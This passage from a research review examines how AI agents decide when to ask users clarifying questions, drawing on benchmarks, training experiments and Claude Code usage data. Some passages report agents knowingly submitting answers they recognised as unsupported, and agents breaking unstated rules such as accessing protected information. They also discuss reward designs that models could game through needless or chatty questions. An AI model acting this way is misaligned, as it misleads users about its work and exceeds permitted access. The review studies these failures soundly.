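| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

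All four models could complete most of the tasks when they had the facts, but failed most of them when they had to ask for the facts. They did worst on code. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models know so many common programming patterns that they can always make a plausible guess, whereas an undefined business term in a database is more obviously missing information.

The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models averaged fewer than two questions per task and proceeded confidently from wrong assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 had a note stating that the database had no column for economic resilience, but it wrote a query using that column anyway. Gemini averaged 6.6 questions on each database task, but many were too broad to target a specific piece of missing information.

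Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues report this in 45 per cent of the database failures in which it pursued the wrong aim, though that is only 9 of 20 runs, and Claude had nobody to ask in those runs. When it could ask, it still did this in 8 of 20 runs, so noticing a gap did not reliably lead it to ask.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that access to a person changes how models fail more than how often they fail. Their figures for Gemini on database tasks don't fit this well. Once it could ask a person, the number of runs in which it never took the necessary step fell from 28 to 3, and the number in which it used a tool wrongly fell from 19 to 14. It also solved about a third of these tasks, up from almost none.

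### The leaderboard in December 2026

Newer models do far better. Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* in December 2026 with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32.

The leaderboard scores are unlabelled, but they are almost certainly success rates rather than Ask-F1. A score of 79.67 per cent corresponds to 239 of 300 tasks, and 77.33 to 232. The margins of error also fit 95 per cent confidence intervals for a success rate over 300 tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex scores 4.33 on the leaderboard, close to its original success rate of just under 4 per cent across both kinds of task and far below its Ask-F1 scores of 22 and 33.

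Claude Opus 4.6 originally solved 24 per cent of the tasks, but the leaderboard lists it at 38.33 per cent. Scale Labs does not explain the difference, and its commentary on the ranking still uses the old figure. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error is under 6 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained about 15 points, while the two GPT models gained less than 1. Claude and Gemini had asked many more questions than the GPT models, so perhaps a change to the test helped models that ask often. The simulated person could now accept more questions, or the limit on the number of steps could be higher, but this is a guess.

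Because of this change, it is safer to compare new models with the leaderboard's own figure for Opus 4.6 than with the original figure. By that comparison, the best success rate has roughly doubled. The top systems, which have to ask for missing information, now solve about as many tasks as the early models did when they were given all of it. Each task requires every missing piece, so the top systems are almost certainly finding most of them.

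A user would still see more failures than these scores suggest, because a user usually gets one attempt rather than the three the benchmark allows. If the three attempts were independent, a system that solved 80 per cent of tasks would succeed in only about 42 per cent of single attempts. In practice, a system that solves a task once is more likely to solve it again, so the figure is probably higher.

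A success rate also doesn't measure over-asking. A system that sent 50 questions per task could rank first if it found every gap within its step limit. Of the 300 tasks, 200 are public, so developers may have trained models on them or on similar ones, as Trinh and colleagues did with a smaller model.

### Asking more often and asking better

Pu and colleagues had agents attempt each shortened task both with and without a user to ask. Some tasks came from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use online tools, and others involved repairing code.

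| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools: runs with a question | 97% | 73% | 50% |
| Online tools: solved without asking | 42% | 39% | 44% |
| Online tools: solved with asking | 74% | 71% | 65% |
| Code: runs with a question | 81% | 11% | 0% |
| Code: solved without asking | 69% | 79% | 73% |
| Code: solved with asking | 91% | 79% | 72% |

All three models improved on the online-tool tasks when they could ask questions. On code, only GPT-5.2 asked often, and it was the only model that improved. Claude scored highest when none of the models could ask, but fell 12 points behind GPT-5.2 when they could, because it tended to continue without asking.

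Asking more questions did not always lead to larger gains. GPT-5.2 and Claude both gained 32 points on the online-tool tasks, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. A language model that reviewed the conversations judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for needless clarification in 38 per cent of the runs where it asked a question.

Agents also adjust to what they hear about the user. Pu and colleagues added a note to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions that described the user either as waiting to answer questions or as a busy executive. They measured the effect on partial credit, the average share of each task's checkpoints that Claude completed, over 300 runs:

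| Note about the user | Questions asked | Partial credit gained by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Claude asked 62 more questions with no note than with the busy executive, and these added 6.6 points. The next 80 added only 2.3. So Claude seems to drop its less useful questions first when it believes the user's time is valuable, as it should according to a decision model. But the busy executive answered as promptly and patiently as the user who was waiting, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these levels of questioning a real executive would prefer.

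### When an answer comes too late

An agent can also ask a good question too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how much an answer helps at different moments, using 84 of the LHAW tasks. They prevented the agents from asking and instead supplied the missing fact in a message from the user, after a set share of the steps that a fully informed agent would need. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, averaged over models.

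| Missing fact | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools: the goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Online tools: which data to use | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code: the goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code: which data to use | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

In the online-tool tasks, learning the goal at the 10 per cent mark was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it at 70 per cent was no better than never learning it. These tasks take only 6 to 20 steps, so the 10 per cent mark comes at the first or second step. An agent that doesn't know what to produce should therefore ask almost at once. If it doesn't know which data to use, it can explore a little first without losing as much.

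Gulati and colleagues write that an answer after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but in their own coding tasks a late answer about the goal, the data or the rules of the task was better than none at every point they tested. This may be because an agent can rewrite code it has already written. The clearest case of harm was in the online-tool tasks, where success was 25 per cent with an answer about data at the 90 per cent mark and 33 per cent with no answer. That is a difference of about two of the 28 combinations of task and model.

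Late answers wasted work. In TheAgentCompany tasks, a fully informed agent would have avoided none of the steps taken before the 10 per cent mark, but 22 per cent of those taken before the 90 per cent mark. Some of those extra steps may have been useful exploration, so 22 per cent is an upper limit on the wasted work.

The advice to ask early is hard to follow when gaps are hidden. In HiL-Bench, an agent that could see only the request found 11 per cent of the gaps, so most good questions can't come at the start. An agent can check the goal before it begins, but it may have to discover other gaps as it works.

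Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43 per cent of the way through and Claude halfway through, which is late for a question about the goal.

A model's ask rate can change a lot from one benchmark to another. In LHAW, the same three models asked in 87, 79 and 32 per cent of runs on tasks from the same company. The models rank in the same order, but their rates differ so much from those above that the choice of tasks and the wording of the instructions must matter a great deal. A single ask rate is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in someone's office.

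### Rules that nobody mentioned

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, tested what happens when nobody replies. They wrote several versions of 48 tasks, leaving out or blurring the goal, the context (such as which source to trust) or the rules about what the agent may do. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. The harness also affected the results. They judged every version by the original instructions, including any rules that the agent never saw.

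To estimate what asking could have achieved, the researchers took each run in which the agent asked something and replaced its result with the same system's average result when it was given full instructions.

| Left out of the instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
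| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents without a goal usually failed to finish, and some stopped to ask. Agents without the rules finished as often as usual but broke the rules almost every time. The estimate rises by only 3.2 points when the rules are missing, which implies that these agents asked in roughly 4 or 5 per cent of runs.

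That is understandable, since an agent without a goal doesn't know what to produce, whereas an agent that hasn't heard of a rule can still carry on. It is also worrying, because an agent can't get permission by guessing correctly. How much blame the agents deserve depends on the rule. In one scheduling task, the full instructions banned access to protected information, and a careful human assistant might have asked about such access even without a ban. The agents may have had no way to suspect other rules.

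The estimates are probably too high, because they assume that any question, whatever its topic, gets the agent all the information the instructions left out, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known this from the start.

Pu and colleagues found that vague wording such as "the file" could be harder for agents than a complete omission, because it led them to make confident assumptions. In AM-Bench, when nobody answered the agents' questions, 12.5 per cent of runs succeeded with the goal missing and 25 per cent with a vague goal. Huang and colleagues estimate that, with answers, 36.6 per cent would succeed with the goal missing and 31.6 per cent with a vague goal. The results are consistent if a vague phrase gives the agent a better chance of guessing right but also makes it less likely to ask.

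### Searching for what only the user knows

An agent that doesn't ask may keep searching instead. When AM-Bench tasks had missing or vague context, agents used about 62 per cent more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than when they had full instructions, and they succeeded far less often. Huang and colleagues suggest that the agents used the extra tokens to find and compare possible sources.

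Claude Opus 4.6 did something similar in HiL-Bench, where it used up to five times as many tokens as the other models. Even when it had someone to ask, it explored without ever taking the decisive step in 21 of the 30 database runs where it failed to use its tools properly. Trinh and colleagues had made sure the answers were not in the files, so searching further could not find them.

The effect on searching is clearest in research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first looked at how three junior researchers used such an agent over two weeks. In 176 of the 203 cases where a researcher reworded a question after seeing an answer, the new version added information. The most common addition was the scope, such as a period or a place, followed by technical terms and then preferences about the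 answer.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from nearly 900 benchmark questions and gave both versions to three research agents. With the vaguest questions, the agents jumped between aspects of the topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but did not use the contents more in later searches, and two of the three agents used them less. More of the words in their searches came from neither the user nor the documents, so the agents were probably relying on what they had learned in training.

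Usually the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they mostly stated an assumption and carried on, and seldom asked. Their reports met the user's original need less well, but the citations supported the claims as reliably as before, so checking the references would not reveal that a report had answered the wrong question.

For three of the four kinds of vague question, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that didn't. Wen and colleagues point out that agents may be more likely to notice large gaps, which do more damage anyway. The result therefore doesn't mean that stating assumptions does harm.

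These studies show agents searching without success, but they don't establish how much searching would have been right. As in the procurement model, the right amount depends on how likely the next search is to succeed and how much of a burden a question would be. None of the three studies recorded either quantity.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

The simulated people in HiL-Bench and LHAW are always available, whereas developers who run several agents often miss the agents' questions. An agent that stops work whenever it asks a question would do well in either benchmark, but in an office it might sit idle for an afternoon waiting for a reply. AM-Bench has the opposite fault, since nobody ever replies.

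Simulated people also always answer correctly. If a real user answered each question correctly 90 per cent of the time, an agent that found all 3.8 gaps in a typical HiL-Bench task would have every question answered correctly in only about 67 per cent of tasks. The benchmark can't test whether an agent would notice a wrong answer, for example because it conflicted with the files.

Simulated people also don't get annoyed. Ask-F1 penalises needless questions, but it doesn't account for a person losing patience as the questions add up. Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three gaps that require a question, so an agent that habitually asked a few questions in every task would rarely be wrong to ask. The same habit would annoy a user whose instructions were complete. LHAW is better in this respect, because 70 of its 285 tasks have harmless gaps that agents can fill themselves. So is *Ask, Relax,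 or Act?*, where the agent should simply act in half of the tasks.

In some ways, though, the simulated person in HiL-Bench is less helpful than a real one. A colleague asked a broad question would probably ask what the agent meant, or mention something else it should know. The simulated person replies only that the question is irrelevant, so some agents might do better with a patient human.

This strictness also discourages combining questions. People might well prefer one message with four questions to four separate messages, since they have to get back to work after each interruption. In HiL-Bench, a question that covers several gaps gets an answer to only one of them. Pu and colleagues' reviewing model also treated combined questions as a fault, and flagged this fault more often than any other. A model tuned to do well on such tests could learn to interrupt its user four times when once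 would have been enough.

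## Training experiments: teaching an agent when to ask

Training experiments try to change the asking behavior that benchmarks measure. Most use reinforcement learning, so researchers have to decide how much to reward and penalize questions. A badly chosen reward can train an agent to ask questions even when it doesn't need the answers.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers usually refine a language model by showing people several replies to the same message and rewarding the kind that people prefer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models not to ask, because the raters see the conversation only up to the reply. At that point, even an answer based on a guess about what the user meant looks more complete than a question.

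Automatic tests can have the same effect. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied a program that also removed punctuation and common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked how the user wanted to split the text and handle errors. A language model rated the first reply more helpful. An automatic test of the code gave both replies zero, because the first reply's program was wrong and the second reply had none. The second reply scored well only when Wu and colleagues simulated the rest of the conversation.

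### Judging a reply by where the conversation ends

Zhang and colleagues applied this remedy to ambiguous factual questions, such as one about "football". They used datasets in which several people had answered the same question, and created one simulated user for each answer. For every question, a model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. The simulated users replied to the clarifying questions, and a second model used their replies to produce final answers. The score for each clarifying question or direct answer was the share of simulated users who got the answer they wanted.

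Suppose three users mean American football and one means soccer. A correct answer about American football satisfies three of the four. A clarifying question can satisfy all four, so it is preferred. But if the model asks and then gets two of the four final answers wrong, the question satisfies only two users, and the direct answer is preferred. Training therefore rewards the model for asking only when it can use the reply. The direct answer is also preferred in a tie, but there is no other penalty for asking, so even a tiny gain in accuracy would justify a question.

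When Llama 3 answered directly, it scored 24.8 out of 100 on a measure of how many of the wanted answers it recovered. A version trained on examples of clarifying questions scored 31.5. Further training on ordinary ratings left that score at 30.9, while further training on later outcomes instead raised it to 36.5. Training on later outcomes beat training on ordinary ratings by 4 to 6 points for all three models tested.

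Those versions asked every time. Another version of Llama 3 could choose whether to ask. It asked about 57 per cent of the time and scored 29.1. The models were not very good at choosing. Llama 2's decisions matched people's judgement of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for asking at random equally often. It did somewhat better on a measure that also took into account whether its direct answer would have been right (61.9 per cent, compared with 55.4). The training seems to have improved what the models asked more than how well they decided when to ask.

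Wu and colleagues extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model play out the next few exchanges. The reward is the average over these continuations of

task success − length penalty + engagement score

The length penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. A language model gives the engagement score, from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B and compared it with the same model given only an instruction to ask follow-up questions. The figures below are for one of their four trained versions.

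| | Untrained | Instructed to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document's similarity to the intended one (0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per mathematics conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

They then tested the coding-trained model on questions about written passages, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent before training, but it also asked needlessly about 28 per cent of the clear ones, up from 10. The difference between the two rates grew from 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model had become better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.

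### Rewarding the questions themselves

A reward given only at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the model's actions earned it. The HiL-Bench benchmark allows each question to be rewarded separately, because each task has several known gaps and a question either hits one or doesn't. In *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) used these rewards to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A question earned 0.3 if it hit a gap and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or asked again about something the agent had already settled. At the end of the task, the agent also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

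Take a task with four gaps, in which the agent asks five questions. Three find different gaps, one is irrelevant and one is a repeat. The total reward is

3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 3/4 = 1.45

An agent that asks nothing gets a reward of zero. The reward has no term for solving the task, so an agent that earns 1.45 for its questions gets that score whether or not its program works. Elfeki and colleagues relied on the benchmark's design, in which no agent can succeed without filling every gap.

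These numbers make speculative questions worthwhile. In a task with four gaps, a hit adds 0.3 plus a quarter, or 0.55, and a miss subtracts 0.1. If p is the chance of a hit, asking raises the expected reward when 0.55p is more than 0.1(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 15 per cent.

The reward can also rank agents differently from Ask-F1, the benchmark's measure of how well an agent asks. An agent that finds all four gaps with 14 questions earns 1.2 + 1 − 1.0 = 1.2. One that finds two gaps with two questions earns 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Training therefore favours the first agent, although its Ask-F1 is 44 per cent and the second's is 67 per cent. The reward's ranking is arguably better for these tasks, since the second agent misses two gaps and is bound to fail.

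Elfeki and colleagues trained a model separately on coding and database work, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks for each. In both, the trained model found more of the gaps, asked more precise questions and solved more of the test tasks. Models trained on only one kind of work also asked better questions in the other, though these gains were smaller.

They conclude from this transfer that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve alone. But it may simply have learned to ask several narrow questions every time. That would have improved its results on both kinds of task, because both had the same tool for asking, the same strict simulated person and at least three gaps per task. Adding tasks with no gaps would help to separate the two explanations. With 30 test tasks, each task changes the success rate by over 3 points, so small gains could be due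 to chance.

In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding a simulated household robot only for finished tasks failed completely to teach it to ask. The robot is told, for example, to bring "the cup" in a home with several cups. It has to search with its camera and can ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, size or location.

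| What the robot earned points for | Success in new homes | Success with harder ambiguities |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 0% | 0% |
| Handling the right object and taking it to the right place | 35% | 17% |
| Thorough searching, useful questions and all of the above | 90% | 65% |

A robot that acts almost at random will hardly ever search, ask, pick up and deliver in the right order, so it probably had no successes to learn from. The points for questions don't explain the whole improvement, because the last version also rewarded the robot for searching the home first.

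To decide which questions were useful, Ramrakhya and colleagues gave another language model the simulator's complete record of the home and had it list the question sequences that would identify the object. If four cups of different colours stand on one table, the robot is rewarded for asking whether the cup is red, but not for asking whether it is on the table. A robot trained instead on about 40,000 example runs that included such questions did less well, succeeding 48 per cent of the time in new homes, and asked fewer questions.

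Both of these methods need a list of the right questions or gaps, but Deng and colleagues' information-gain reward needs only the user's true goal. An irrelevant exchange tends to clutter the conversation and lower the probability the model assigns to that goal, so it earns a lower reward than not asking.

Researchers trained a small model of 1.7 billion parameters, called a clarifier here, to work alongside an agent and interrupt with a question after a tool call. With one agent, training cut the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6 per cent without a clarifier to 27.3 per cent with the trained one, whereas an untrained model almost five times as large lowered success slightly. The gain was larger on airline tasks (5.4 points), which were absent from the training, than on the shop tasks the clarifier had practised (1.4 points).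 However, there were only 50 airline tasks, so a gain of 5.4 points amounts to fewer than three additional successes per agent.

Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that a language model judged to be good. With one agent, success on the airline tasks then fell to 8.0 per cent, from 14.3 per cent without any clarifier, so evidently a question that the model judges to be good may still not help.

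### Charging for the person's effort

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, penalize questions according to how much effort they require from the user, which none of the rewards described so far does. They gave the agent reports of software faults shortened from an average of 194 words to 11, and gave a simulated user the full versions. A question counts as easy if the full report contains the answer. If the user has to think about it and then say they don't know, the agent loses 0.1. If answering would take extra work, such as reading the code, the agent loses 0.5. An agent whose questions are all easy gets a bonus of 0.05. The total is added to a task score between 0 and 1.

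With these penalties, a question that sends the user off to read code is worthwhile only if it raises the task score by more than half a point. Easy questions carry no penalty, and ten of them earn the same bonus as one. But in the experiments on interruption, even brief questions took people away from their work. The learning rule also limits each total to between 0 and 1, so an agent that fails completely receives no further penalty for wasting the user's time.

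Even so, the prices had a large effect in Sun and colleagues' preliminary runs:

| | Questions per task | Good questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| No prices | 4.65 | 2.39 |
| Penalties | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 |

The penalties and bonus together removed nearly all the bad questions, but also more than half of the good ones. Some of the good questions removed may have been unnecessary, but an agent might still do worse by asking only one good question when its user would gladly have answered two.

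In the main experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a model with 36 billion parameters to find which parts of a program needed changing. Training with the full reward raised its score on the shortened reports from 38.6 to 56.3. Training on the task score alone raised it to 56.8, so the other parts of the reward did not improve the work. They did make the agent less demanding, with 76 per cent of sessions requiring little effort from the user, compared with 42 per cent when it was trained on the task score alone.

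Unlike the HiL-Bench run, this training included complete reports, about one in 13. The trained agent asked about every shortened report, up from half before training, and still rarely asked when the report was complete. The distinction was fairly easy to learn, since shortened and complete reports differed so much in length (11 words versus 194).

No single penalty for asking suits everybody, and Sun and colleagues partly address this by giving each simulated user a preference. Some want questions only at the start, some answer only multiple-choice questions, and some want none at all. The agent loses reward if it ignores the preference. After training, it followed the user's preference in 89 per cent of the sessions where it asked something, up from 69. It also followed new preferences better than a version trained without this part of the reward. But the eight new preferences were about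 form, such as writing in Italian, avoiding commas or including a joke, so they can't show whether the agent would recognise how much a new user minds being interrupted.

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained separate versions of their robot with different question allowances, from the minimum a task required to four more. The robot lost points for each question over its limit. Versions with larger allowances asked more questions and succeeded more often. A household could choose the version it preferred, but the limits are not strict. In new homes, the version with the standard allowance, which was the minimum, asked 2.6 times that many questions.

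A fixed penalty for asking also doesn't reflect the stakes. Every task in Sun and colleagues' training has a maximum reward of 1, so the penalty for a question is the same relative to that reward whether the agent is renaming a file or deleting a customer database. A designer could instead describe the stakes and the user's situation at the start of each training task and vary the penalty to match. Models can use such information to some extent, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked fewer questions when Pu and colleagues told it that its user was a busy executive.

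### Instructions instead of training

Anyone who uses an agent can change its instructions in minutes. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They ran HiL-Bench tasks in May 2026 in several harnesses that developers use for real work, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. With the standard settings, the agents rarely used their built-in tools for asking. Some harnesses discourage questions once the agent moves from planning to writing code.

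The researchers then added written guidance on when and how to ask, along with a second tool for asking. Codex responded most when told that it must ask and would fail the task otherwise. Its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 7 to 53 per cent. With the same instruction, Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions. Trinh and colleagues report in one place that its success rate rose from 3 to 15 per cent, and in another that it reached 12 per cent.

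Claude Code was more sensitive to a different sentence in the guidance, which let agents skip a question if they could settle the matter from the existing code. Claude Code used this permission to justify guesses. When the researchers ruled out even "implicit answers from the codebase", its success rate improved by 22 per cent, apparently a relative increase. The change did not help Codex, which was already asking about as much as it could. Trinh and colleagues found that guidance that helps in one harness can do harm in another.

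The model and the harness changed together, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference. The harness clearly matters, though, since GPT-5.5 asked early in the research harness SWE-agent but explored first in Codex. Part of the improvement may also come from the new tool rather than the wording, because the agents used it far more readily than their own.

Both changes also suit HiL-Bench better than ordinary work, because every task in the benchmark has gaps. In ordinary work, an agent banned from inferring from the code would ask a colleague for things it could look up. The success rates quickly became outdated, since newer systems do far better on the benchmark.

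Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest why training may still be worthwhile. In every simulated task, their instructed model did better than the untrained model but worse than the trained one. It also tended to ask questions whether or not it needed to, because the instruction was the same for every conversation.

### Habits learned from simulated people

A model in training adapts to whoever answers its questions. Deng and colleagues noticed that if the simulated user is too helpful, the model can earn the reward by asking a generic question, because the user reveals the whole goal in reply. They made their simulated user reveal information only in response to specific, relevant questions. This stops the model from relying on generic questions, but it may also teach the model to avoid broad questions when they would be useful, since real people often answer them by volunteering what they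 want.

Zhang and colleagues' simulated users had the correct answers to their own factual questions and used them to write replies. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer word for word, but a reply can still hint at it. Such hints would explain why clarifying questions helped so much even on unambiguous questions, where Llama 3 scored 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues think that asking can help a model recover the right answer in general. But a real person who asks who won a match doesn't know the answer, so at least some of this gain would probably disappear with real users.

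The engagement score in Wu and colleagues' reward carries a similar risk, because a model could raise it by being chatty. In the document task, engagement rose from 0.46 before training to 0.92 after, a much larger change than in document quality. The length penalty discourages chattiness, but only up to its cap.

Researchers can also teach a model to question a person without simulating one in training. Wang and colleagues' Minecraft agent, which consults an expert after repeated failures, uses a model trained on general-knowledge questions that require several facts. The model learned to query an outside source, read the result and query again. In the game, the same command sends its questions to a human expert. Success improved most on the hardest tasks, so the skill of asking follow-up questions seems to carry over. However, the training didn't account for the fact that an expert, unlike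 a search engine, gets tired, so only the fixed rule about failures limits how often the agent starts a conversation.

Sun and colleagues replaced the language model that had played the user with four others, and their agent's task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. Testing with a different simulated user is a weak check on these results, though, because language models resemble one another in patience and fluency more than they resemble a tired programmer.

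### Tests with real people

Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the model instructed to ask, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with the trained model, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time than with the untrained model and 15.6 per cent less than with the instructed one. These figures imply that people took about 6 per cent longer with the instructed model than with the untrained one, although the same instruction had helped with simulated users.

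One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". The trained model had a milder version of this problem, asking one participant to repeat information they had already given. Other participants liked the trained model's questions because they raised things they hadn't considered. Writing is a favourable case for asking because the participants started with only a rough idea and the questions helped them develop it.

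Sun and colleagues tested their agent on 100 real software faults with 33 people who had programming experience. The participants tried to fix each fault with the trained agent, its untrained version and GPT-5.

| | Untrained | Trained | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| Faults resolved | 70% | 71% | 85% |

The trained agent asked something in 98 per cent of sessions, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-5 and the untrained agent. Participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79 per cent of sessions, and they more often felt that the other two asked too few. But the extra questions hardly changed how many faults the agent resolved, perhaps partly because Sun and colleagues had trained it only to locate faults, not repair them.

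People therefore rated the agent higher for nearly the same results. That makes satisfaction risky to train on, particularly because Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered an assistant's questions were more satisfied and accepted more of its faulty answers.

The simulated user was also an inaccurate model of people's effort. In training, the agent had almost stopped asking questions that required extra work, but with real programmers it asked more of these than the other two agents did, as well as more easy ones. Some participants found its questions excessive or too general, and it sometimes repeated itself without making progress when they couldn't supply a detail. This happened even though participants could see the full description of the fault and the correct repair, which an ordinary user would not have.

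Participants in both studies were paid to sit with the agent and had nothing else to do. Their ratings reflect how it feels to answer questions during a conversation, so a penalty for interrupting based on those ratings would probably be too low for someone busy with other work.

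## Usage data and developers' written rules for software agents

Companies that sell agents have records of people using them for their own work, often while busy with something else. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from its coding agent, Claude Code, for late 2025 and early 2026. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the sessions, so a Claude model classified them and the researchers worked with the grouped results.

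### How often Claude Code stops, and why

The study counts turns, each of which begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so the user is probably still at the screen when a question appears. But the longest turn in every thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. After 45 minutes, the user has probably moved on to other work.

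Anthropic sorted 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by the complexity of the user's goal. As complexity rose, Claude Code asked more questions and users interrupted it more, but questions increased faster. Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a forum repost of the study's summary, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, questions were also more than twice as common as interruptions on the most complex tasks.

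To find out why each side stopped the work, Anthropic had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
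| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Requests for access or approval account for 23 per cent of Claude Code's stops, and usually only a person can grant them. It is harder to judge whether stops in the two largest groups, 56 per cent together, are necessary. If Claude Code offers two ways to organise a database, the user may care a great deal which one it uses, or may have delegated the job to avoid such choices. A request for test results is necessary if the agent can't reach the machine the test runs on, but not if it could have run the test itself.

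The interruptions also had mixed causes. Some of the 32 per cent must be cases where the agent guessed without asking and the user caught it in time, but others were ordinary mistakes that no question would have prevented. Another 14 per cent of interruptions came from users who had enough help or wanted to take over, so these interruptions don't suggest that anything had gone wrong.

### Why the counts can't show whether a question was needed

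How often an agent asks questions doesn't show whether it asks the right ones. For example, two agents could each ask a question in 15 out of 100 turns. One might ask only for information that the user alone can provide, while the other asks questions whose answers are in the project's files and guesses wrongly in 15 other turns.

To tell such agents apart, Anthropic would need to know what would have happened without each question. It could check whether the answer changed what the agent did next or was already in the files. A stronger test would hold back a random sample of questions on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, let the agent act on its best guess, and compare the results.

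Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. An agent that misses most gaps could also ask more questions on complex tasks. If simple tasks have one gap and complex tasks have five, an agent that notices one gap in five will average 0.2 questions on the simple tasks and 1 on the complex ones, while guessing at 80 per cent of the gaps in both.

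Anthropic adds that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the rate. In this mode, Claude Code works out a plan with the user before it changes any files. If people use it mainly for complex tasks, some of the extra questions on those tasks come from the mode rather than from the model's uncertainty.

### What changes with experience

By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions.

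Anthropic explains experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a change in how people supervise agents. New users check each action beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a problem. They may also give it harder tasks, which would need more correction.

Another weakness of the comparison is that it covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anthropic published the study on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. The most experienced users in the data are therefore also unusually heavy users, who may have worked differently from the start.

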